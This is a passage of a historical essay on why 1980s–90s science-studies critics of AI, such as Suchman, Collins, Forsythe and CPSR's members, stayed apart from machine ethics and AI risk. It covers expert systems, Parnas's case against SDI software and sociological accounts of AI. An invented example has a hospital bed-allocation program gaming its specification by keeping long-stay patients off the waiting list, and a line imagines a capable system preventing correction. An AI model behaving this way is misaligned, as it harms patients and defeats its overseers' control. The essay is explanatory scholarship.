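# Why the science-studies critics of AI in the 1980s and 1990s stayed apart from machine ethics and AI risk

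## Who the critics were, and what machine ethics and AI risk are

In the 1980s and 1990s, some anthropologists, sociologists, feminist scholars and dissenting computer scientists wrote critical studies of artificial intelligence (AI). They treated AI programs as the products of particular people, laboratories and funders, and asked whose work and assumptions had gone into them. Most of these critics belonged to science and technology studies (STS), also called science studies, the academic field that examines how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and for whom. Philosophers and other computer scientists asked how a machine might follow moral rules, and how people could keep control of a machine far more capable than any then in existence. Their questions led to machine ethics and the study of AI risk. Both fields drew very little on the critics' work, and the critics mostly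 ignored both fields.

### AI around 1985

The AI of the mid-1980s ran largely on rules that people wrote by hand. Its best-known product was the expert system, a program that drew conclusions from rules collected from human specialists. The historian Thomas Haigh describes how these systems were built in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, say a doctor who treated blood infections, and turned the answers into candidate rules. The engineer loaded the rules into an inference engine, a general program that chains rules together until it reaches a conclusion, and ran test cases. When a conclusion was wrong, the engineer traced the chain back to the faulty rule and asked the doctor what to change. Mycin, a Stanford program, diagnosed blood infections in this way. Its builders later removed the medical rules and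 kept the reasoning part as a shell that others could fill with rules from other fields. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the work, held that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could equal a professional's judgement.

XCON was the commercial showpiece. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to translate customers' computer orders into instructions for the factory. It started with 480 rules. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, a figure that appeared in sales talk for years.

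Planning programs worked differently. A programmer described the present situation, the desired situation and the permitted actions, and the program searched for a sequence of actions that led from the first to the second. Soar, a large project of the AI pioneer Allen Newell, belonged to this tradition. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) describes it as going through the states of a problem looking for a solution that matched its goal. So AI in 1985 already had "goals", but only in the modest sense that a person supplied a goal and the program searched until it found a match. Outside a very small artificial world, the possible sequences multiplied so fast that the computer ran out of time and memory before it found one.

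Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry for an STS encyclopedia, declines to define the term, arguing that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The textbooks of the 1980s give her some support, since the boundaries they set for the field now look arbitrary. They taught symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, and barely covered neural networks, the forerunners of today's systems. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences. The AI that most of the critics encountered was therefore symbolic.

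The boom's funding depended on large promises and at least one large threat. In 1958 Newell and Herbert Simon had predicted in print that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The prediction failed, and Garvey (2018) argues in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that by the late 1970s American funders no longer paid for such promises. Feigenbaum appealed to a threat instead. In 1981 he gave a keynote speech in Tokyo praising Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year national computing programme, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. His 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck called for a national response. Within months the United States had two, a research consortium of 13 companies and the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative. Britain followed with a programme of about $500 million and Europe with one of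 $1.5 billion over five years. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA and become a critic of his own field, reviewed the book that year. He pointed out that a quarter of a century earlier, Simon and Newell had described the ambitions it attributed to the Japanese as nearly achieved.

Monberg (2006), in *Conceptions of the Social that Stand Behind Artificial Intelligence Decision Making*, calls AI "a product of military funding". This is close to true of the leading American laboratories, and Garvey also names DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as the main funder of both the first and second AI booms. But Monberg's description leaves out companies. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, reports that estimates of commercial investment in expert systems reach about $1 billion for 1985 alone.

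Some insiders saw the end coming. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of "deep unease" among his colleagues and sketched a worst case for the next five years: the army's self-driving vehicles fail to roll, the startups close, the large firms lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects to keep their grants. Some people, he said, already had a name for this, the "AI winter". Much of it came to pass. DARPA gave up its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert-system software did not last. Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM puts much of the blame for the commercial failure on staffing. Firms that had bought software to automate expertise discovered that they had to hire new experts to look after it, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its rules and the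 systems around them. (Haigh thinks this was the only real AI winter. Garvey and Senator count an earlier one in the 1970s. Nobody in this argument doubts the later one.)

Senator adds the technical reasons that expert systems could not learn and were brittle, meaning that their answers became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. He also gives a reason that has little to do with software, which is that the programs often did only a small part of a professional's job. Solving medical diagnosis brought doctors little benefit because diagnosis is a small part of their work. Finding that out in advance would have required observing doctors at work, and several of the critics observed people at work for a living.

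### The critics

Expert systems rested on a theory of knowledge in which an expert's skill consists of rules, an interview can bring out those rules, and the rules mean the same thing once they are in the machine. Sociologists and anthropologists had spent years studying how people acquire and share skills, and they had grounds to doubt each of these assumptions. Planning programs rested on a theory of action in which people first make a plan and then carry it out.

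Lucy Suchman took up that theory of action. According to her Lancaster University profile, *Professor Lucy Suchman*, she received a doctorate in anthropology from Berkeley in 1984 and spent twenty years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where she studied people using machines in ordinary workplaces. Cambridge University Press published her dissertation in 1987 as *Plans and Situated Actions*. Since then she has asked, as she puts it in a later essay, "what understandings of the human" AI and robotics build in. She was also a founding member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that campaigned against military reliance on computers.

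Harry Collins came from the sociology of scientific knowledge, the branch of STS that studies how scientists come to agree on what they know. Collins (1992), in *Artificial Experts*, argued that no one can write down in symbols everything a community knows, and that much of machines' apparent ability comes from the way people fit them into social life. For example, a pocket calculator gives useful answers because the person using it knows what to ask, when to round, and when a result must come from a mistyped key. Collins was later president of the Society for Social Studies of Science, the main learned society in STS (JASSS, *Harry Collins*). Suchman was also president of the society.

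Steve Woolgar, also a sociologist, had made his name with a study of a biology laboratory. His *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985) surveyed what people were saying about AI and expert systems and noted, among other things, a strong rhetoric of progress. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, did fieldwork among the builders of expert systems in their laboratories. Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist of science and work, wrote about how groups with different aims cooperate, and took part in AI researchers' discussions of how to divide a problem among many programs.

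Alison Adam is harder to classify. She wrote as a feminist philosopher of knowledge but lectured in computation at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology. In *Artificial Knowing* (Adam, 1998), she asked whose knowledge the big symbolic systems contained. Her main cases were Soar and Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to type all of common sense into a computer. She also proposed a system of her own. Keyes and Creel describe it as a legal advice program that would show a woman past cases resembling her own injury and let her decide whether to go to court.

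The remaining three were computer scientists by training. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a 1971 program that answered typed English questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks. He later said that he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue, which students of AI read for decades, and that the program never worked robustly even in its own small world. He moved into human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. Philip Agre took his doctorate in AI at MIT and then used the methods of the humanities to examine his own field. He wanted a "critical technical practice" that would combine "the craft work of design" with critique. Brian Cantwell Smith, who was also a philosopher, wrote about what it means for a program to represent the world, and about why proving a program correct does not show that it will do the right thing when people use it.

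"Science studies" is therefore a loose label for these nine people. It fits Collins, Woolgar, Forsythe and Star well. It fits Suchman less well, because a photocopier company employed her for twenty years, and it barely fits Winograd, Agre and Smith, who argued alongside the STS scholars but worked in computing. The sociologists also disagreed with each other. Woolgar examined how people draw and argue over the presumed line between human and machine behaviour, whereas Collins tried in his book to establish where the line lies.

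The critics all approached AI as a social artifact, explaining its workings and effects by the people, institutions and work around it. People in computing also use a related word, "sociotechnical", for treating a technology and the organisation that uses it as one system.

### Machine ethics, AI risk and alignment

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines that follow moral rules or reason about them. Some of its writers also ask whether a machine could be an artificial moral agent, one that can itself act rightly or wrongly, so that its makers would not deserve all the praise or blame. AI risk is the study of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, above all by escaping human control. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. The alignment community consists of the researchers and organisations whose main problem is aligning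 advanced AI. These fields mostly took shape after 2000, although a few of their founding texts are decades older.

An invented example shows how the terms differ. A hospital installs a program to allocate beds and instructs it to keep the average waiting time as low as possible. The average falls fastest if patients who would need a bed for weeks never reach the list, so the program keeps them off it. This meets the program's specification, the formal statement of what it should achieve, in a way that nobody at the hospital intended. Researchers call this specification gaming, and it is a failure of alignment. A machine ethicist would ask whether the program may move a sicker patient ahead of one who has waited longer, on what principle, and whether it could give its reasons. Someone who studies AI risk would probably ignore the program, since it is too weak to do much harm outside the hospital,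 and worry instead about a much more capable system with a target specified just as carelessly and the means to prevent anyone from correcting it.

Alignment, machine ethics and AI risk don't always coincide. A program that helps its user commit fraud is aligned with that user, but any machine ethicist would object to it. A program with excellent moral rules might refuse to do what its owner wants. Some of the catastrophes that AI risk covers involve no misalignment, for instance if people use an obedient system to develop a weapon.

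Still, all three usually describe the machine as a goal-directed agent, a system that chooses actions because they serve an objective. In the hospital, the critics would have started by asking who chose average waiting time as the number to reduce, whose typing keeps the bed records accurate, and who is responsible when a patient dies at home. Such questions later became common in AI ethics. That field is broader than machine ethics and deals mainly with how AI systems, and the organisations that run them, affect people.

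### Four explanations for the separation

Four explanations for the distance between the critics and the later fields deserve a test.

One explanation is that they studied different things. The critics wrote about people making and using programs, while machine ethicists and risk researchers wrote about what a program itself might choose to do. On this view, they had hardly anything to disagree about. If it is right, then on the rare occasions when the two sides met, they should have argued more about what the subject was than about any particular claim.

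Another explanation is institutional. People read the journals they hope to publish in and go to the conferences their colleagues attend, and nobody needed to know the AI risk literature to get a job in STS, or the STS literature to get a job in AI risk. If so, people from the two sides who shared a building, an employer or a conference should have cited and answered each other more than others did.

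Capability scepticism, the doubt that AI systems can or will do what their promoters claim, would also explain why the critics stayed apart from machine ethics and AI risk. Promoters claimed a great deal in the 1980s, and a scholar who thinks that a machine will never hold an ordinary conversation has no reason to plan for one that outwits its owners. This explanation can be tested against later events, because AI systems have changed enormously since then. If critics stayed away for this reason, they should have returned to the question as the systems improved, or found other reasons to stay away.

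The last explanation concerns who started each line of work and who paid for it. The people who began the study of AI risk had different training and funding from the critics, and newcomers to any field tend to read what its founders read. If this was the main cause, the separation should have persisted even after the original reasons for it had weakened.

These explanations are compatible, and the same fact can support two of them. For example, a donor who endows a new institute is a patron and also creates an institution. A sociologist's doubt that machines will ever act on their own is also a motive to study the people who operate them.

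## 1981–1991: Computer professionals against military AI and missile-defence software

In 1981 a few researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) set up an internal mailing list for colleagues worried about nuclear war. American computer science depended largely on military funding, but PARC had a reputation as a place where researchers could work without DARPA money. Severo Ornstein, who helped start the list, had worked early in his career on SAGE, a military air-defence computer system. People from Stanford joined the discussion, and at a meeting in the summer of 1982 the group named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR).

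*From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) tells the history of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) from archives and interviews with seven of its leading members. Three of the critics helped lead the organisation. Brian Cantwell Smith was its first president, Lucy Suchman co-directed the Palo Alto chapter, and Terry Winograd was president by 1989. CPSR took as its model Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members opposed nuclear war as doctors. CPSR's members would also speak as experts, on how computers fail. An early CPSR advertisement for the San Jose Mercury News warned that a computer failure or a human error, alone or together, could start a nuclear war by accident.

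This was plausible. Borning (1987), a computer scientist active in CPSR, described a false alarm in which screens at the headquarters of the American bomber force showed submarine-launched missiles approaching, then land-based ones. The command that ran the warning network had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews still started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii.

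### The case against Strategic Computing

CPSR's main targets were two military programmes of 1983. In March President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was supposed to do this by detecting a Soviet attack, telling warheads from decoys and destroying the missiles in flight. People would have almost no time to intervene, so computers would have to run the battle. The other programme, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, was devoted to AI and was the Pentagon's response to the alarm about Japan.

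DARPA named three first applications in its plan: an autonomous vehicle, a "pilot's associate" and a battle management system for a group of ships around an aircraft carrier. The journalist David Beers explained them to newspaper readers in *The Divided Mind of …* (Beers, 1987). The vehicle was essentially a self-driving tank. The pilot's associate would converse in English and help the pilot navigate and choose targets. The battle management system would track friendly and hostile forces and advise the commander on strategy. Before Strategic Computing, DARPA had given AI researchers between $20 million and $25 million a year and mostly left them alone. In 1986 it awarded more than $140 million under the program. The National Science Foundation, the next largest federal source, had about $6 million for AI.

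Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published CPSR's objection in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1984. They wrote that AI systems, like any other computer system, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and they called this a fundamental limit on reliability. Since war is full of such situations, they concluded that nobody should use these systems to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

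The argument also applies to more capable AI. A better program might cope with more surprises, but its builders would still not know which ones it would mishandle. This complicates the idea that doubts about AI's capabilities kept the critics away from AI risk. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman expected a catastrophe if generals relied on AI because they doubted what its promoters said about it. They feared that a program in control of weapons would make a mistake, but did not suggest that it might have an objective of its own.

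Many of their colleagues wanted the programme. Mark Stefik, who also worked at PARC, defended it in 1985. Finn and DuPont report that supporters like him saw a chance to change computer science research for generations, which was what CPSR feared. DARPA's managers had included the military applications partly to satisfy the generals and to justify the money to Congress. Strategic Computing lasted ten years and cost about a billion dollars. Roland and Shiman wrote its history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), at first under a DARPA contract that ended early after much difficulty.

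### Parnas's argument about missile defence

David Parnas, CPSR's most effective ally against SDI, did not share all of its objections. He was a computer science professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and a consultant to the US Navy. Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported that he resigned in the summer of 1985 from a panel of nine scientists advising the Pentagon on SDI's computing. With his resignation Parnas submitted eight short essays, which several journals then published. In the introduction to Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, he says that his conclusions do not rest on political or policy judgements. He had never objected to defence research and had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft.

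He first asks why engineers can trust most of what they build. Continuous functions describe an analog device such as a simple amplifier, so as long as its parts stay within their normal range, a small change in input makes a correspondingly small change in output. Digital devices jump between discrete states, so engineers cannot reason about them this way and have to test the states instead. Testing works when there are few states. It also works for most computer hardware, which consists of many copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively one at a time.

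Software has a vast number of states and very little repetition. A program with just 100 independent yes-or-no settings has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, roughly 10<sup>30</sup>, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A tester also cannot infer much from neighbouring cases, because changing one setting may send the program down an entirely different path. Parnas thought no improvement in technology would remove this difference between software and the rest of engineering.

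Parnas explains that people can nevertheless rely on software every day because programmers develop it by trial and error. They expect to be wrong the first time, spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it, and release it once they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management. Users then find more errors. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam technicians wrote debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

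SDI would have had to do without nearly all of this. Software that recognises and tracks missiles relies on assumptions about how missiles and decoys behave, and the enemy could change that behaviour on the day of the attack. The enemy would also be destroying parts of the network. Existing methods for coping with breakdowns had succeeded only where failures were predictable, rare and independent of each other, and where the computers had spare capacity and could safely miss a deadline. A realistic test would have required something very like a nuclear war. In the real war, which might last about an hour, nobody would have had time to find and repair a fault. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

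He then considered the proposed remedies. Better software engineering methods would help, but he was already leading a Navy project to demonstrate them, which had begun in 1977, was supposed to take two to four years, and was still running. He had learned from it that the methods work best for people who have built something similar before, and nobody had built anything like SDI. Mathematical proof would not solve the problem either. A proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but SDI had no specification, and if someone wrote one, no proof could show that it described what people wanted. Smith made a related argument in "The Limits of Correctness".

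Parnas was most critical of AI. He distrusted programs made from experts' rules, because the rules turned out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and programmers patched them with a new rule for every failure. He complained that enthusiasts always cited the same success, a program for configuring VAX computers (DEC's XCON), and he had read that it had become a "maintenance nightmare". For SDI, knowledge engineers also could not get the rules by interviewing experts, because nobody was an expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight.

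The last essay is about money, and Parnas introduces it by saying that its subject is not computer science. Colleagues had told him privately that the software was impossible but that the project would pay for good research. He replied that the Pentagon's funding officials were seldom successful researchers or experienced builders of systems, and so could not tell good proposals from bad. Nobody on his own panel had built actual battle-management software, and every member stood to profit if the programme continued. His resignation letter, which Finn and DuPont quote, describes speakers who "could not hide their delight" at technical challenges that came from an unattainable goal. A sociologist of science could have written much of this, but Parnas treated it as separate from his case against the software, which did not depend on it.

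### The replies

In the autumn of 1985 CPSR's Boston chapter held a debate at MIT on whether anyone could meet the computing requirements of Star Wars. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum argued that nobody could. They debated two men who had stayed on the Pentagon's panel, Charles Seitz, the inventor of a well-known parallel computer, and Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman. When the moderator said that planners wanted the system to maintain a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, some of the audience laughed, because they knew how hard it is to keep many separate copies of the same information in agreement, even in peacetime. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, turned recordings of the debate into teaching material for computing students.

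Seitz argued that everything depended on the choice of architecture. If the designers arranged the computers in a hierarchy, with each level summarising for the one above, engineers could build and test the system in modules. Cohen suggested that the software's size might become an asset, and offered the space shuttle as a precedent for large and complex software. Parnas answered that NASA could postpone a launch at the last second, whereas no president could phone the Soviet Union to postpone a war. Bowyer's summary of the exchange is fair, though he admits it is oversimplified. In it, Parnas says "We can't test it" and Seitz replies "We can build it."

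The argument moved to a Senate subcommittee that December. Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, reported that Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories compared SDI with the telephone network, which was more reliable than any of its parts because it could absorb small failures. Parnas pointed out that the telephone network had been in heavy use for years and had no enemy trying to make it fail. Cohen said critics dwelt on software because progress in sensors and other equipment had undercut their earlier technical objections.

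John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given AI its name, thought so too. In a note of December 1984, *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (McCarthy, 1984), he proposed an organisation of that name to promote useful applications of computers, such as a database that would expose people with bogus medical and legal degrees. He did not mention weapons or the existing CPSR. By the following July, in the drafts that make up *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), he was accusing SDI's scientific critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help a political cause.

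McCarthy mainly argued that no principle of computer science limits the size of a program that people can make reliable. He said programmers could simulate attacks harsher than any real one and check proofs of the critical parts by computer. He cited AT&T's switching software, which had worked when the company turned it on. The July drafts compare it to a program of 10 million instructions, while *Statement on SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), from August, gives its size as close to 50 million lines. He also argued that the system didn't have to be perfect to deter an attack, and that partial protection was better than none. In September he made his views public in the *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an e-mail digest on computer accidents (Shore, McCarthy and Moore, 1985). Weizenbaum had objected that SDI offered a technical solution to a moral problem. McCarthy replied that people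 had made progress on hardly any moral problems except those they could partly turn into technical ones, and gave contraception as an example.

McCarthy was right that no theorem rules out a reliable program of this size. Parnas sometimes said flatly that nobody could build the system, but his argument supports the narrower claim that nobody could have good reason to trust it before the war began. Simulation does not answer that claim, because a simulated attack contains only the tricks its programmers have thought of. McCarthy's remark about deterrence is a better reply, because an attacker would also be unsure whether the defence worked and might hold back. But Reagan had asked for much more than a defence that makes an attacker hesitate.

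Bowyer judges that Parnas was essentially correct and that Seitz did not refute him. The later record he gives mostly supports this. By the early 2000s the United States had tried 20 times in fifteen years to hit one missile with another, succeeded six times, and made no real attempt against a target that used decoys or evasion. A team that reviewed one contractor's software for picking out warheads found that it worked properly, provided that the Pentagon had the right information about the enemy's warheads and decoys. Parnas had based his case on the lack of that information. By then, however, the plans involved only a handful of missiles, and Bowyer notes that people who accept Parnas's argument for the 1980s often think the smaller system feasible. He explains that engineers might give it enough spare capacity to survive some failures.

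Little of this dispute was about AI. Parnas, the most prominent critic of SDI, thought AI would be no help to it. McCarthy, the most prominent AI researcher involved, wrote in his notes for a 1987 debate, *sdi debate* (McCarthy, 1987), that the system needed neither AI nor automatic proof, though both might be useful.

### Wrong, or merely unworkable?

CPSR's members disagreed about whether to argue that computerised weapons were wrong or that they would not work. Suchman often led these discussions, and Smith firmly favoured the technical argument. Finn and DuPont treat making that argument as a moral act, because people who questioned the reliability of their own products risked losing contracts and sometimes their jobs. The technical argument also had practical advantages. Many groups condemned the arms race, but few could explain why its software would fail. Members could make the argument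 without agreeing about politics, and it suited CPSR's status as an educational non-profit, which could not lobby for particular laws.

In *Statement on Star Wars*, other computer scientists, all of Berkeley, announced that they would refuse to work on SDI and called the programme "deeply misguided, dangerous, and enormously expensive" (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985). Better software could, at least in principle, answer an objection based on unreliability, but it could not answer this one. The unreliability objection also does not address who decides what computer scientists work on.

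Suchman told Beers that she had always opposed taking military money but was now helping with a project that DARPA partly funded. This bothered her even though the work was too abstract for immediate use in weapons. She said that a researcher who wanted a grant from the National Science Foundation had to write an enormous proposal and submit it to strict peer review, for perhaps a couple of hundred thousand dollars. At DARPA, she said, a researcher with the right contacts described the work, suggested some military relevance and tried to catch an official's imagination. She was sad to see "very unwarlike colleagues" organising their research around military applications as a result. Suchman was describing AI as a social artifact, explaining what researchers built by how they got their money. CPSR included little of this in its public case against SDI and Strategic Computing, where it presented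 AI mainly as unreliable equipment.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Gary Chapman, CPSR's executive director, raised concerns beyond reliability. When Beers visited him for the 1987 article, Chapman brought out a publicity photograph of the Robotic Ranger, an experimental Grumman Corporation vehicle with two weapon barrels and a camera. According to the caption, the camera provided "autonomous target acquisition" and distinguished friend from foe. Chapman took this to mean the machine would decide who the enemy was and then fire. Grumman replied that a person at the other end of a three-kilometre optical fibre could overrule it. The Army, meanwhile, was asking for missiles that would search for armoured vehicles and choose which to attack.

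Chapman called such machines "killer robots". He ranked them with nuclear weapons as a crisis in scientific ethics because they would take humans out of the act of war. He also believed that the Geneva Conventions already banned them. He had consulted Telford Taylor, the American chief prosecutor at the Nuremberg trials, and was planning a public campaign to take the case to the United Nations and the World Court. Unlike the objection in the Bulletin article, his would apply even to a robot that never made a mistake, and it closely resembles the arguments that campaigners against autonomous weapons made decades later.

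In the same year Chapman and David Bellin published the essay collection *Computers in Battle*. Jonathan Jacky, who had written in The Atlantic in 1985 about SDI's software, contributed the chapter on Strategic Computing. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a web page that collects these writings, Jacky says that the chapter explains DARPA's central role in launching American computer science and the tensions that followed when a "formerly benevolent sponsor of generic research became militant and politicized". He also criticized the computer scientists who defended the programme for what he calls their "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". His argument went beyond reliability, explaining the research programme by who funded it and by the interests of the people who took the money. According to the list of contents that Rodney Hoffman posted in the *Forum on Risks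 to the Public in Computers and Related Systems* (Martin, Morris and colleagues, 1987), Parnas and Borning wrote on reliability, while other contributors covered AI as a military technology, the history of computers and weapons, and the effect of military money on academic computer science.

Chapman and Jacky therefore came close to two later concerns: whether a machine should ever choose whom to kill, and how a powerful funder affects a field. They were much further from AI risk in the sense of a system escaping control. Chapman's robot would be dangerous because people had decided to let it choose targets, and in his view they could decide not to.

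### Civil liberties, and the end of the weapons work

CPSR took up civil liberties more or less by accident. In the mid-1980s Chapman and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter, and good articles on computers and privacy kept arriving. At first members made the same kind of argument they had made about military software. When the FBI planned to expand its national crime database, they argued that the system was too unreliable and would flag innocent people. The bureau dropped a proposed feature for tracking individuals' movements. CPSR also had groups on computers in the workplace and ran the first American conference on participatory design, the Scandinavian practice in which workers help design the systems they will use.

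CPSR peaked in 1988–89, with 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members. But as the Cold War ended, charitable foundations stopped giving, and in 1989 CPSR nearly ran out of money to pay its staff. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a new group campaigning for freedom online, rescued it in 1990 with $275,000, the largest single gift CPSR ever received. The EFF's founders, who included the software millionaire Mitch Kapor and the former Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow, earmarked the money for work on civil liberties online. Finn and DuPont found that in CPSR's next newsletter, Barlow's writing and the EFF's mission statement had replaced almost every mention of CPSR's usual subjects.

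The founders did not like CPSR's move into civil liberties. Before a leadership retreat in February 1991, Winograd wrote that lawyers were now producing most of the civil liberties work and that his own professional knowledge had little to do with it. He suggested splitting CPSR in two. Ornstein saw no way to claim that CPSR's expertise covered these problems. Suchman remarked that people used "drift" and "development" interchangeably to describe where CPSR was going. A board member, Jeff Johnson, wanted to revive the work on reliability and risk, since critical military systems still existed whether or not the Cold War was over. Membership was down to 2,100 by then and fell to 1,800 by 1995. CPSR lasted until 2013, with its membership still shrinking.

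CPSR's newer work, on privacy, continued in the organisations and events it helped to start. It started the conference on Computers, Freedom and Privacy, helped to pay for the first meeting of Privacy International, and in 1994 co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a lobbying group in Washington. Finn and DuPont name no comparable successor for the work on AI and weapons. Chapman had already left to start a project on the peaceful use of technology.

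This probably affected what came later, though nobody can show how much. CPSR had brought critics of AI and people who built it into one organisation, where they argued about catastrophe. In 1987 its local chapter had 280 members, and Chapman told Beers that a disproportionate number of the new ones were AI specialists. The weapons programmes had given them a common subject. By 1991 that subject had lost its urgency, the market for expert systems had collapsed, and the one large donor was funding other work. CPSR did not reject the study of AI risk, which hardly existed yet as a field. But when organisations devoted to AI risk appeared, mostly after 2000, CPSR no longer had a strong programme on dangerous AI that their founders could have joined or argued with.

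The reliability argument survived better among software engineers, as a lesson about systems that must not fail. But by 2002 most American students had never heard the arguments, so Bowyer wrote his course on the MIT debate.

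## 1985–1998: AI described as a social product, not as an agent with goals

In its public campaigns, CPSR treated AI as equipment that might fail. In the same years Suchman, along with scholars who had no part in the campaigns, asked what sort of thing an AI program is and what would explain it. The main answers, which date from 1985 to 1996, differ on many points, but none describes a machine that pursues an objective of its own.

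### Talk, craft, omitted work and command

Woolgar studied how people come to call machines intelligent. In *Why not a Sociology of Machines?*, his survey of talk about AI, he found that people disagreed widely even about how far the field had got. He connected this with "interpretive flexibility", a term from the sociology of science for how one result can support several readings until people settle on one. Someone who thinks that intelligence means solving hard problems will call a good chess program intelligent, while someone else will conclude from the same program that chess never needed much intelligence. In this account, agency lies with the people talking, who decide where to draw the line between humans and machines. Woolgar thought these debates were also about humans. In a 1987 essay quoted by Vinkhuyzen and Whalen, he calls them "the reverse side of the coin" to debates about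 what humans can do and are entitled to.

Vaux (1999), one of Woolgar's doctoral students, later applied the approach to the selling of AI. *Social and Epistemological Bases of Technology Transfer* compared how people explained AI to different audiences. Vendors complained that hype had ruined their market, but Vaux found that disclaimers of hype, more than hype itself, had always accompanied the selling of AI. Salesmen who gave these disclaimers were also making claims about what AI really was.

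Suchman (2021), in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, published a 1986 conference talk that suggests why a user alone at a keyboard sees intelligence in a machine. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had watched students ask a counsellor questions about their lives and piece together sensible advice from his answers, which were in fact random. People treat what they hear as evidence of an underlying meaning and fill in the rest themselves. Suchman thought that users of Weizenbaum's ELIZA were doing the same. Weizenbaum had pointed to his program's simple procedures to argue that it was not intelligent, whereas Suchman wanted to know how its users made a conversation out of what it printed.

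She also noticed that some designers now hoped users would understand a machine through "the intentions of the artifact itself", whereas a tool had always had to convey its designer's intentions. The example she knew best was a photocopier with a computerised "expert" adviser, the machine at the centre of her *Plans and Situated Actions*. A user answered some opening questions, and the adviser matched the answers to a goal and the goal to a procedure that the designer had written in advance. After that it could detect only a few physical events, such as a pressed button or paper leaving a tray. The goal in the system was therefore a guess about what the user wanted, and the plan for reaching it was the designer's.

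Suchman and her colleague Randall Trigg then turned to AI researchers. *Artificial intelligence as craftwork* (1993) studies two of them at a whiteboard in the early stages of building a program, as they decide how to represent the behaviour it should reproduce. The chapter opens with a warning from Bruno Latour, Woolgar's co-author on the laboratory study, against crediting the scientific mind with what hands, eyes and signs do. Suchman and Trigg accordingly explain the theory of mind that came out of such sessions as "socially organized craftsmanship", which two people produced using talk, marker pens and diagrams. In this account, the researchers have most of the agency, the whiteboard has a little, and the future program has none because it is still only a set of marks that the researchers are arguing over.

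Forsythe, whose fieldwork lasted several years, reported in "The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence" (1993) what the knowledge engineers she studied counted as work. They counted thinking about problems and writing programs, but not the meetings, teaching, email and care of the machines that took up much of their day. Following Star, Forsythe called these omissions deletions. She argued that the engineers made the same deletions when they interviewed a specialist, because they wrote down the reasoning the specialist could state and left out what the specialist picked up from colleagues or did without thinking. In this account, an expert system is brittle partly because of what its builders think knowledge is, and agency lies with the engineers, whose assumptions continue to have effects after they leave the project. *Everybody knows what a pothole is* (Bennett, Catanzariti and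 Tollon, 2025) takes a similar approach, describing networks of human and machine labour as a form of intelligence that underlies AI.

The historian Paul Edwards worked on a much larger scale. *The Closed World* (1996) draws on military records, scientific papers, novels and films to explain why American computing, including AI, took the form it did. Edwards argues that Cold War planners wanted to treat the world as a closed system that commanders could survey and control from one room. Computers made this seem possible, and the ambition gave the armed forces a reason to pay for computers. The book begins with Operation Igloo White, in which the US Air Force scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and sent their signals to computers in Thailand, which helped direct bombers to trucks. North Vietnamese troops learned to fool the sensors with tape recordings of truck engines. Edwards attributes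 agency mostly to the armed forces and to a shared way of talking and thinking, although the machines help sustain it.

Of these accounts, Forsythe's claim about brittleness is the easiest to test, because someone could add the omitted knowledge and see whether the program improves. The whiteboard study is based on very close observation, but of only two people. Edwards's account explains the most and is the hardest to disprove, since a national mood can explain both the programs that worked and those that failed. It also fits the United States better than Japan, where a civilian ministry paid for the Fifth Generation.

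### The 1989 dispute over discovery programs

In 1989, the philosopher Peter Slezak argued in the journal *Social Studies of Science* that computer programs had refuted the "strong programme", the doctrine that sociologists should explain true and false scientific beliefs in the same way, by looking for what caused people to hold them. His evidence was a family of programs by Herbert Simon and his colleagues, the best known of which was BACON.

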